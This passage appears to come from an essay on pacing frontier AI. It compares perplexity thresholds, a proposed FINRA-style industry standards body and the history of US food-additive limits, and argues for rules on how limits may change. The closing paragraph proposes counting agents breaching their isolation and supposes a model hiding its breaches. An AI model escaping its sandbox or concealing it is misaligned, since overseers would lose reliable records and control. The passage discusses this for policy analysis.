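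They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A model that on average gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower scores are better. Perplexity is easy to calculate and harder to argue about than "dramatic acceleration", but it doesn't measure danger. Further training can make a model much better at hacking while its perplexity barely changes, so a company could stay within the limit and still add risk. OpenAI's leaders want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, which relates more directly to the danger.

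A third plan, from the industry, is a standards body that would vet models before release and slow the industry if necessary. Demis Hassabis proposed one in July, modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under a federal regulator's supervision (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). OpenAI said in September that it was working on such a body with Anthropic and Google. It will reportedly be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

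A shared body could limit the total risk across companies, which no single framework can do. FINRA can enforce its rules because brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to it, and expulsion can end a career. A voluntary club of three companies would have less power, since an expelled member would lose only its membership. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself, and notes that the man proposing to slow the race runs the company that is winning it. That is a good reason to keep the leading companies from writing the rules alone, but a weaker reason to reject a rule that would bind them too.

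The president can veto any federal bill. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University told Stanton that he expected the administration to veto whatever they passed.

### When the limit itself is wrong

Anchors hold bad limits as firmly as good ones. *Radical Optionality* describes the dilemma for governments, which may lock in poor rules if they act too early or lose the chance to govern at all if they act too late.

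American food law shows how a safety limit can go wrong. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals, at any dose. The zero limit was unambiguous, but chemists then learned to detect ever smaller traces. In 1977 regulators proposed banning the sweetener saccharin because large doses had given rats bladder cancer. The public objected, and Congress blocked the ban within months. Scientists later concluded that the tumours came from a process particular to rats. In 1996 Congress exempted pesticide residues from the zero limit and required a "reasonable certainty" of no harm instead.

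Congress had left regulators no way to weigh new evidence, so it had to override its own rule for saccharin, and it did so under public pressure before the science was settled. A rigid limit can therefore lead to the hurried loosening it was meant to prevent. This would happen sooner with AI, because its hazards change faster than those of sweeteners. A law written in 2019 to address fears of fake news from GPT-2 would have burdened many harmless models by 2026 and done nothing about hacking.

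It seems better to set rules for changing a limit than to make the limit permanent. The rules for twin-engine airliners did this by stating in advance what record was required for longer flights. An AI version could let a company loosen a limit only after publishing specified evidence, getting an outsider's agreement and waiting a set time, but tighten it immediately. But if a limit is too strict, people go without a useful model for months while the evidence comes in. Someone who thinks AI will soon cure diseases will expect people to die because of the delay.

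A company also has to be able to gather the evidence without running the risk in question. Aviation regulators could count engine shutdowns because they sometimes happen and aircraft nearly always survive them. For AI, the nearest equivalent may be cases where agents breach their isolation. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000 runs, a company would need about 30,000 varied runs without a breach, which is feasible for a firm that runs agents all day. But nobody knows how closely such breaches track the chance of a catastrophe, and if a model learned to hide its breaches, the company would also record none.
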